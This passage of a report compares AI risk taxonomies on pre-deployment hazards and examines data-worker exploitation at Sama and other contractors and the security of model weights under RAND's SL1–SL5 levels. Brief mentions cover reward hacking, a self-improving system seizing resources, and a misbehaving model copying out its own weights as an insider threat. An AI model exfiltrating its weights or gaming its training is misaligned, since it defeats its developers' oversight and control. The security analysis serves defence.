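The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists twelve risk areas. One of them, "value chain and component integration", is broad enough to include a contractor that supplies labelled data. But in a draft of the profile, NIST limited the scope to risks "novel to or exacerbated by" the use of generative AI. Badly paid piecework long predates generative AI, so the exploitation of data workers would fall within that scope only if generative AI makes it worse.

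### Stolen weights

Theft from a developer fits more easily into the existing headings. Yampolskiy lists hackers who break into unfinished projects to "modify or steal their source code" among the deliberate dangers before deployment, though this concerns code rather than weights. He discusses them alongside sabotage by a programmer, a tester or "even janitor", because his main interest is how a system becomes unsafe.

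In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's outcome taxonomy, weight theft fits most naturally under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". The definition of that category includes "unauthorized access", which clearly covers copying weights from a company's server, so weight theft fits without the broad reading that data labour requires.

But the same subdomain also includes attacks that make a released chatbot produce unsafe answers. A company could do well at making its chatbot harder to manipulate but neglect to guard its servers, or the reverse. A document could therefore cover this subdomain thoroughly without mentioning how to protect weights.

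A single theft can also be classified under different headings, depending on which part of the incident a document emphasises. The privacy subdomain's definition includes the loss of confidential intellectual property, which could cover the copied weights. If the document concentrates on what the thief does next, a coder might choose "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and the classification would not show that a theft occurred.

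Eticas makes a finer division in its security category, which separates attacks specific to AI from ordinary weaknesses in access control and infrastructure, and from harmful use. The first group includes model extraction, which usually means reconstructing a model from its answers to many queries. Copying the weights from a badly protected server would belong in the second group.

### Accidents, internal use and research practices

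Two of the taxonomies include training accidents in which a flawed scoring rule teaches a system the wrong behaviour. Yampolskiy lists badly chosen weights in the "fitness function", the formula that scores a system, among mistakes made before deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative mentions reward hacking.

Accidents that injure outsiders during a test are harder to find in the taxonomies. Yampolskiy comes close when he considers a system that improves itself during development and seizes resources that others need. Galdon Clavell and colleagues warn that an agent with permission to delete things may interpret an instruction too broadly, but their category for agents does not distinguish between testing and customer use.

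Of the five hazards, internal use fits an outcome-based list least well, because it is defined by who uses the model and when, not by what goes wrong. If an unreleased model inserts a faulty line into its developer's code, someone classifying the event could file it under misaligned goals or lack of robustness, as they would if a released model made the same mistake at a bank. Either heading records the fault but not that nobody outside the company was in a position to notice it. A stage-based list could have a stage for internal use, but neither Schnitzer and colleagues nor Yampolskiy includes one.

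The taxonomies list unsafe research practices under several different headings. Schnitzer and colleagues include insufficient documentation of development and the use of test data for training, which makes later testing on that data worthless. Solaiman and colleagues ask evaluators to examine how they obtain consent, because studies of social harm often need highly personal information. Yampolskiy warns against uploading the brain of an "unvetted human" as the basis for an AI.

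The MIT AI Risk Initiative covers corner-cutting under "Competitive dynamics", in which developers in a race become more likely to release unsafe systems. That description omits cases where a company skips a safety review and harms someone in an experiment but never releases anything.

### The eight taxonomies compared

In the table, "named" means that a heading or its description refers to the hazard or to a clear example of it. "Implied" means that a broader entry could reasonably include the hazard, and "absent" means that no entry would naturally include it. The rows for NIST and for Galdon Clavell and colleagues use their main headings and published definitions, so narrower entries under them could change some marks.

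| Taxonomy | Exploitation of data workers | Accidents in training and testing | Internal use of unreleased models | Theft of model weights | Unsafe research practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy (2015) | Absent | Named: mistakes in the "fitness function" | Absent | Named, as theft of "source code" | Implied: use of an "unvetted human" |
| Aliman and colleagues (2020) | Absent | Implied: "poorly designed" AI | Absent | Absent | Absent |
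| Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | Excluded by name: "ghost workers" | Excluded with other risks of training | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Solaiman and colleagues (2023) | Named: "data and content moderation labor" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied: consent in evaluations |
| Schnitzer and colleagues (2023) | Absent | Implied: "poor model design choices" | Implied: "inappropriate degree of automation" | Absent | Implied: "insufficient AI development documentation" |
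| NIST (2024) | Implied: "value chain and component integration" | Absent | Absent | Implied: "information security" | Absent |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative (2026) | Implied: "decline in employment quality" | Named: "reward hacking" | Implied: conflict with human goals | Implied: "security vulnerabilities" | Implied: "competitive dynamics" |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues (2026) | Absent | Implied: agents' "unintended consequences" | Implied: agents with "reduced human involvement" | Implied: "system security" | Implied: "governance" |

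Only four of the 40 cells are marked "named", and two of those are in the oldest taxonomy. Theft and research practices are mostly implied or absent. The treatment of data workers varies most, from a full category to a deliberate exclusion, and they don't appear in four of the lists.

The eight taxonomies are not a random sample of the dozens that exist, and two of them share an author and a grid, so the proportions can't be generalized to other taxonomies. Another reader might also move some marks between "implied" and "absent", because terms like "information security" and "governance" can be read broadly enough to cover many hazards.

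Comparing one taxonomy with another may not uncover these gaps. Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked their list against NIST's twelve areas and found that it covered seven directly and four partially, and missed one, intellectual property. This is a sensible test, but it can only reveal omissions that NIST did not share. Neither list has a main heading for internal use, so the check could not have exposed that gap.

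The wording of a taxonomy also doesn't show how anyone behaves. The contributors to the guide by Solaiman and colleagues include people from OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The guide has a category for data labour, but that isn't evidence that any of these companies checks the conditions it describes. The researchers who left "ghost workers" out of their 2021 report worked mainly at DeepMind, but the omission isn't evidence of how DeepMind paid or supported its annotators. Solaiman and colleagues blame a lack of regulation for companies publishing little or nothing about crowdwork. They add that the workers, whose jobs are insecure, may be unable to document poor conditions themselves.

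## Interviews, surveys and court records on data workers

Some data workers have documented their conditions, mostly with help from journalists, campaigners and unions. Workers in Kenya, the United States, Colombia, the Philippines and elsewhere describe low or unpredictable pay, tight time limits and little help with the effects of disturbing material. Because nearly all of them volunteered to speak, their accounts are good evidence that such conditions exist but not of how common they are.

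### How a task reaches a worker

Suppose a developer wants to stop its chatbot from producing violent sexual stories. Its engineers need a filter that recognises such stories, and they need labelled examples to train it. To label a passage, a worker reads it, assigns it a category such as "sexual violence", and goes on to the next one. Once the engineers have trained the filter on thousands of labelled passages, they can use it to remove similar text from the chatbot's training data and to check answers before a user sees them.

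Other workers teach the chatbot more directly, by writing good answers for it to imitate or by choosing the better of two answers it gave to the same question. The developer turns these choices into a score for reinforcement learning. Before release, workers also red-team the chatbot, which means trying to provoke false, biased or abusive answers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a study of American data workers by AWU-CWA, a union for Google's staff and contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. It also describes people who secretly do the job of a supposedly automated product. What they type can then become training data for the automated version.

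Content moderators, who review posts on social media, often work for the same contractors as data labellers and see the same kinds of material, and researchers tend to interview the two groups together. But a moderator who removes a video from Facebook is maintaining a website already in use. That work is part of AI development only to the extent that the moderator's decisions or the cleaned-up posts later go into training data. Much of the evidence on psychological harm comes from moderators, so it applies to labellers only where they handle similar material under similar conditions.

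The developer often employs none of these people. Google, for example, buys rating work from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms, including Digitive and Cynet, which puts those raters two contracts away from Google. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggest that GlobalLogic may use this arrangement to make the staffing firms compete on labour costs. The arrangement also means that people doing similar work can have different rights to holidays and sick pay.

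Developers also find data workers through online platforms such as Outlier, Mercor and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Many of these workers are independent contractors, who in the United States have no legal right to a minimum wage, overtime or compensation for injuries at work. Some platforms recruit specialists, because a developer that wants its model to answer biology questions needs people who can tell when an answer is wrong. Specialist work can pay far more than labelling in Nairobi, and specialists can usually choose their hours.

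The boundary between expert work and ordinary labelling is less clear in practice. One scientist with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her employer recruited experts in particular areas of biology but gave them nearly all the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. A former Outlier worker described a red-teaming job with a two-hour limit, in which anyone who failed to make the model misbehave in time was not paid. When failed attempts are unpaid, workers can earn much less than a high hourly rate suggests.

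### Sama's contracts with OpenAI

The most detailed account of a single contract is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME magazine by Perrigo (2023). It describes work that OpenAI gave to Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Nairobi. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers on the project.

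Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in detail. Sama's labels went into a filter for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a year later. Three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, with a team for each. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 per hour of work.

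Sama disputed several of Perrigo's findings.

| Point in dispute | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Sessions were rare and unhelpful, and some workers could get only group sessions | Workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups |

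A worker who labels 250 passages in nine hours has just over two minutes for each, while one who labels 70 has nearly eight. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so the faster rate would force people to skim the longer ones. The higher figures come from three employees' recollections, and Perrigo does not mention a document that shows which figure is right. Even at Sama's figure of 70, a labeller would read at least 7,000 words a day, much of it about abuse or violence.

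The evidence on pay is firmer because Perrigo had payslips. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic $170 a month plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content. They took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. The bottom of Sama's own range is also below $1.52. The comparison probably overstates the gap a little, since the workers' figures are after tax and a legal minimum is normally before tax.

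All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a passage he had read. They were four of about 36 workers, so their accounts can't show how many of their colleagues felt the same.

Sama's contracts with OpenAI ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document classed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, and that it cancelled all its work for OpenAI once its East African staff objected. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened the files.

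Four employees told Perrigo that managers gave them a different reason for ending the OpenAI work, namely his 14 February 2022 article about Sama's Facebook moderators. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the work. Both explanations may be true. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. The bonus had been 29% of the labellers' combined basic pay and bonus.

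In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and all language work to focus on labelling images. That May, 150 African AI workers voted to form a union, according to TIME. One of those who spoke publicly was Richard Mathenge, who had read and classified toxic text for the OpenAI project.

### Interview studies and inquiries led by workers

Interviews with larger groups suggest that workers at other contractors face problems like those at Sama. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a study by the labour-rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. The workers described post-traumatic stress, dependence on drugs or alcohol, exploitative contracts and retaliation against people who complained or tried to organise. Another summary, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and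 data labelling*, gives 116 workers and leaves out Ghana. The discrepancy hardly affects the findings, but it matters somewhat because the study's case rests partly on its size.

Equidem's interviews can establish that a kind of treatment occurs in several countries and under several contractors. But they can't show how common post-traumatic stress is, because Equidem didn't choose the 113 people at random or compare them with similar people in other jobs. Mixing moderators with labellers adds to the difficulty, since labelling pictures of street signs is a very different job from watching killings.

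Equidem's *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025) draws on more than 200 interviews across the Gulf, Africa, Latin America and Asia. The interviewees include food-delivery riders, so this is not a second sample of 200 data workers. The report's main contribution is the argument that companies such as Meta and OpenAI avoid responsibility for working conditions by hiring through outsourcing firms, much as delivery platforms do through logistics firms.

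The Data Workers' Inquiry gives data workers control of the research. The sociologist Milagros Miceli leads the project, which began with 15 co-researchers from Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Germany, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Workers' Inquiry*. The project's website later listed data workers from 19 inquiries, with Brazil and France among the added countries. Each worker chooses a question and a format, such as an essay, a comic or a documentary, and spends two to four months on the inquiry. The project pays them for all their hours.

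Data workers who research their own workplaces can find things that a visiting interviewer would miss, because they know which questions matter on the job and can talk to colleagues who would not trust an outsider. But according to the Data Workers' Inquiry's account of its method, the organisers mainly choose people who already belong to a union, works council, community or advocacy group. Such people probably know more about their rights than most data workers, and may also have more grievances. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, 2025) presents the approach as a research method and reports no empirical findings.

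The Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026) draws on the accounts of eleven current and former TikTok workers, whose names were changed. They include moderators, staff who help users at risk of suicide, and analysts who check whether the platform's rules are accurate. Most of the work they describe concerns a platform already in use. The study was completed before TikTok laid off many of its London safety staff in August 2025.

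### A survey of American data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The union announced the results that September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. The respondents worked for at least 28 contractors and platforms, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

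Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. The median was $14.60 an hour for part-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors, although the contractor figure is based on only 21 responses. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly for food or medical costs, and 22% had at some point been homeless because they could not afford housing. The survey does not show whether they were data workers at the time. The median respondent had been with their current employer for only a year.

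Unpaid waiting lowers workers' effective hourly pay. About a quarter of respondents spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for waiting. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes $11.76 an hour overall. A rater in Missouri told the researchers that the state minimum was $13.75. Whether paying this way would be illegal depends on whether the waiting legally counts as work. Of the 22 respondents who had calculated their own effective pay, 73% believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

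AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. That is plainly wrong for pay in dollars, since $15 is at least seven times what the labellers in Nairobi took home, though prices in the two countries differ greatly. The two groups are more alike relative to their own labour markets. Both did work essential to a valuable product for roughly the local legal minimum, under contracts that could end at short notice.

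The mental health findings cover the support employers offered but do not include diagnoses. About 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. Most could opt out or move to another project, but a Telus worker said there might then be no tasks. When asked what help their employer offered, 62% said none. Another 22% had access to therapy by phone or video, 11% had paid "wellness time", and 1% had a limit on how long they could spend with sensitive material.

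Time limits may also affect the finished model. Among respondents with a target time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus rater gave the example of a three-hour video that he had to check for rule violations in five minutes, with no pay for extra time. If he guesses, the developer gets a bad label, which may eventually lead the model to give a user a bad answer. Poor working conditions could plausibly harm users in this way, but the survey measured workers' opinions of their time limits, not errors in their labels.

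A union that wants to organise data workers has an interest in showing that they need organising, and people with complaints are more likely to fill in its questionnaire. Satisfied workers, or those too afraid to answer, could easily be missing. Some published figures are also inconsistent. For example, the share who worry about money is given as 86%, but the shares for "often" and "sometimes" add up to 89%. Unpaid waiting and missing health support are still plausible, but it would be unwise to apply the percentages to all American data workers.

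### Private footage from smart glasses

In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, reported that Sama's annotators in Nairobi were reviewing private recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The reporters had interviewed more than 30 Sama employees. The annotators labelled objects and scenes so that the glasses' AI features would recognise them, and checked whether the voice assistant had answered correctly.

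Several workers said they had seen bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet or having sex. One described a wearer who put the glasses on a bedside table before his wife came in and undressed, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers say Meta Ray-Ban AI glasses expose intimate moments* (2026). Software blurred faces before the footage reached Nairobi, but a former Meta employee said it sometimes failed in poor light. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* also reports that the annotators had signed extensive confidentiality agreements, worked under cameras and feared dismissal if they asked questions.

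The case involves harm both before and after release. The glasses were already on sale when the wearers and the people around them lost their privacy. The annotators were preparing data for improved versions of the system, and an entry that recorded only the loss of privacy would omit them.

On 31 March Kenya's data-protection regulator confirmed that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative. On 16 April, 48 days after the Swedish report, Sama gave notice of redundancy to 1,108 employees in Nairobi because Meta was ending the contract. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to change its mind. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) mentions speculation that Meta was distancing itself from the scandal, but the timing alone can't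 establish why Meta left.

### Lawsuits in Kenya and the United States

Kenyan courts have been dealing with claims from Sama's former Facebook moderators for years. One of them, Daniel Motaung, alleges human trafficking and unfair dismissal. In a larger case, 185 former moderators accuse Sama and Meta of illegally dismissing them and having other contractors blacklist them. They are seeking $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each.

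Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, and the Court of Appeal rejected the argument, according to News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless*. Without such a ruling, a developer that uses a contractor abroad might expect only the contractor to face the workers in court. The ruling concerned where the moderators can sue and did not decide whether their allegations are true. The larger case was still pending in April 2026, and legal experts expected both cases to continue after Meta ended its contract with Sama.

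On 9 November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama, one of the defendants, was closing down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors. If the moderators win, Sama may have little left to pay them, so their claim against Meta becomes more important. A week later, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) described renewed pressure on Meta over moderators in Nairobi who say the job damaged their mental health.

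The American lawsuit over the smart glasses concerns the people in the footage rather than the workers who labelled it. The federal suit quickly followed the Swedish report, as Fortune (2026) noted in March. The plaintiffs allege that Meta misled buyers by advertising the glasses as designed for privacy while sending recordings to human reviewers and using them to train AI. By September they had amended the complaint to cover bystanders recorded by wearers, according to a later article in Fortune (2026). A win for the plaintiffs could reduce how much intimate material reaches annotators, but it would not directly affect their pay.

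Labour law protects some data workers better than others. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires member states to presume that a person is an employee if a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. Governments have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The rule could help a rater in Lisbon whom a platform treats as self-employed, but not a labeller in Nairobi, who is outside the Union. Even if it had applied there, it would have made little difference at Sama, where the workers were already employees.

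### What the companies say in reply

Sama has long described itself as an ethical employer that pays living wages and provides medical cover and counselling. The payslips from 2021 and 2022 are hard to reconcile with that description, but they cover one project and can't show what Sama paid its image annotators in 2026. Sama pointed out that OpenAI's $12.50 an hour had to pay for premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checks as well as labellers' wages, which is a fair objection to treating the whole difference between the fee and the wages as profit. Still, paying each labeller another dollar an hour would have taken only 8% of the fee, before tax.

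OpenAI replied in 2023 that Sama managed pay and mental-health support, and that OpenAI set no productivity targets. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that there were limits on exposure to explicit material. The $70 bonus casts doubt on whether workers could refuse without penalty, because a labeller who moved to other work would lose it. OpenAI's explanation also shows how neither company may take responsibility when the developer relies on the contractor's assurances and the contractor has to meet the developer's deadlines within an agreed budget.

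In response to Equidem's findings, Meta said that it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock, on-site support from trained practitioners, and Remotasks, a labelling platform, mentioned an anonymous hotline, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI said that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, though such claims may be hard to confirm if the workers are anonymous and their employer controls the records. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not reply.

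Most disputes over counselling are about whether workers can use it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that employers always offer moderators some support, but its quality varies. Moderators employed directly in Britain and the United States generally had good care when they needed it, whereas TikTok moderators at Telus in Turkey had to give up their "wellness breaks" to see the psychologist. Similarly, Sama could have had licensed therapists on call while labellers with quotas had no time to see them. Appointment records, unlike a list of benefits, would show how often workers went.

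The companies' best argument is that they provide jobs. Sama claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty, and the workers valued the income. When managers told the OpenAI team in 2022 that the company wanted to spare them such material, the employees answered that the work supported their families. In the American survey, people with disabilities or young children liked that they could work from home and choose their hours.

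A job can do avoidable damage even if it is better than the alternatives. Limiting exposure or paying for waiting time would raise a developer's costs, but no evidence suggests that either would make the work uneconomic. The jobs have also been very insecure. More than 1,100 people lost theirs through Meta's departure alone, and Sama itself was in liquidation seven months later.

### Confidentiality agreements and the missing headcount

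These job losses give workers another reason to keep quiet, besides the confidentiality agreements that annotators in Nairobi and raters in the United States describe. One American rater said hers made it hard even to describe her experience on a CV. Employers can also make it harder for colleagues to share their experiences. According to The Nation (2025), GlobalLogic banned the use of social channels during working hours soon after a worker survey circulated.

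Confidentiality agreements protect real interests, such as the privacy of a stranger whose bank card an annotator sees, or a developer's secrets that a contractor could leak. But an agreement broad enough to cover pay and working conditions also keeps outsiders from getting the evidence they need to check a company's claims. The effect on the studies is uncertain. People with the worst experiences may be too frightened to take part, which would make conditions look better than they are, but campaigners and unions are more likely to reach people who are angry, which would have the opposite effect. Researchers cannot tell from the interviews which bias is larger.

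Nobody has a reliable count of data workers either. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think the companies behind the main AI models rely on tens of thousands, but say there isn't enough public data to determine the size of the global workforce. AFP (2025) cited a consultancy's estimate that data labelling was a $3.8 billion market in 2024 and would exceed $17 billion within five years. Market size doesn't show how many people do the work, though, because a million dollars could pay a few specialists in California or hundreds of labellers in Nairobi.

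Researchers can't draw a random sample of data workers without a list of them, and surveying more volunteers doesn't fix that. Contractors have such lists in their payrolls. A labour inspector with access to the payrolls of a few large contractors could find out what workers earn and interview some of them at random, which would be more informative than another hundred interviews with volunteers.

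## Threat models, prosecutions and breach reports on stolen weights and compromised suppliers

No public case shows a government stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). In the known cases, people leaked weights that a developer had already shared, an engineer copied designs for AI computing systems, and outsiders used a restricted model without permission. But security specialists expect states to try, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concluded that no developer could yet protect a model against the most determined attempts.

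### What a thief gains

When customers use a model over the internet, its weights normally stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can see what customers ask, block dangerous requests and close accounts. Anthropic, for example, found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Someone who runs a stolen copy on their own hardware escapes all these controls, and the developer can't recall the copy.

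A thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. People already do this to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless".

Some thieves might not need to retrain a stolen model to make it refuse less. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report explains that when the company tests a model, it also produces a version that refuses fewer requests, partly to estimate the worst that could happen if someone stole the model. That internal version could be more useful to a criminal than the finished product.

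Theft is also much cheaper than training. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. By contrast, running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

Model weights can be stolen well before release. Engineers save copies during training so that a hardware failure doesn't wipe out weeks of work, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the final model. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, service to customers over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own computers. The first three can all occur before the developer has any customers.

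### How RAND built its threat model

A threat model describes who might attack something, how, and with what resources. Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts for theirs. (They give 31 in their conclusion, but the breakdown in their methods adds up to 32.) Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. The team also searched academic papers, official documents, commercial reports and the press.

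They listed 38 methods of attack in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code or misusing someone's login. The other five cover techniques specific to AI, ways of reaching isolated networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The team included a method if it found evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that are not public. A few entries therefore rest on testimony that readers can't check.

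The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each of five kinds of attacker was to succeed with each method. The attackers ranged from amateurs to the best-resourced states. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and Nevo's team combined their views by judgement instead of calculating an average. The imagined victim was an average technology company with basic security, so the scores are a poor guide to the odds against a developer with strong defences. They are mainly useful for showing which attackers can attempt which methods. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals could easily overlook them.

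RAND used these estimates to derive five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The requirements are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also meets those of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Staff need more than a password to log in |
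| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system |
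| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

SL2 leaves out attacks by a company's own staff, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

The speed limit at SL4 works because weights are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte leave per second, copying them all would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. At one gigabyte per second, it would take about 33 minutes. A written answer to a customer needs only a few kilobytes, so in principle ordinary use could continue. Some of RAND's experts thought the measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

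They disagreed even more about what would stop a state. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, so the lower levels have much firmer support than the upper ones.

### Plans for the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it.

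The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. They are planning for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

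The main example of a target is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a company would get a growing share of a model's value from using it internally rather than selling it. The model most worth stealing might therefore be one the company hasn't released.

Under the draft, a developer would train and use its models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in smaller enclosures within that network, each in a single building and running only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights in even if the other defences failed, and staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted drives.

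Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that rule could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help. Current AI chips aren't secure enough either, since some of their protections depend on the host computer and their makers don't promise that the chips will resist physical attacks. New security features in chips take years to develop, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them now.

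The draft also treats a misbehaving AI model that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider, though it has no measures specific to that threat yet. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this does not imply that they endorse all of it or that either company has promised to comply.

### What Anthropic claims to meet

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, ASL-3 should protect weights from most attackers, including criminal gangs, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale, but it covers roughly the same range of attackers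 as the similarly named SL3 on RAND's scale.

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's verdict on SL5 to show how hard it would be for one company to meet the highest standards alone (Anthropic, 2026). Its security plans are now public goals on which the company will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. One goal is to start research into unconventional ways of reaching "unprecedented levels of information security". According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy's recommendations to the industry name RAND's SL4, though this does not amount to a claim that Anthropic already meets that level.

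In its risk report of the same month, Anthropic assumes that its ordinary security makes it hard for one of its models to copy out weights. It treats a test that showed otherwise as a reason to revisit its safety argument. The company acknowledges that defending against well-resourced attackers will matter more as models improve.

Outsiders' estimates of the industry are close to this. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. He or she added that none of this is public. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at about SL3. If these estimates are right, the leading developers could probably resist a criminal gang but not a determined state.

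### Weights that leaked from outsiders

RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta offered its model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and within weeks someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

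Both cases show that a developer can't get weights back once they are circulating. The cases are weaker evidence about theft before release, because both companies had already given the weights to outsiders. Both leaks probably count as post-deployment under the definition in *The AI Risk Repository*.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft involved trade secrets about computing systems, not weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains its models. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded files from Google's network to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors' totals range from more than 500 files to more than 1,000. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the material covered Google's specialised AI chips, a custom networking component, and the software that makes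 thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

A young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer a few months after the uploads began. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document as saying the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors said that Ding told Google about neither company, and that an intern used his identification card to make him seem to be in the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

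In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that, at the time of the uploads, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

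On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the trade-secret counts. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

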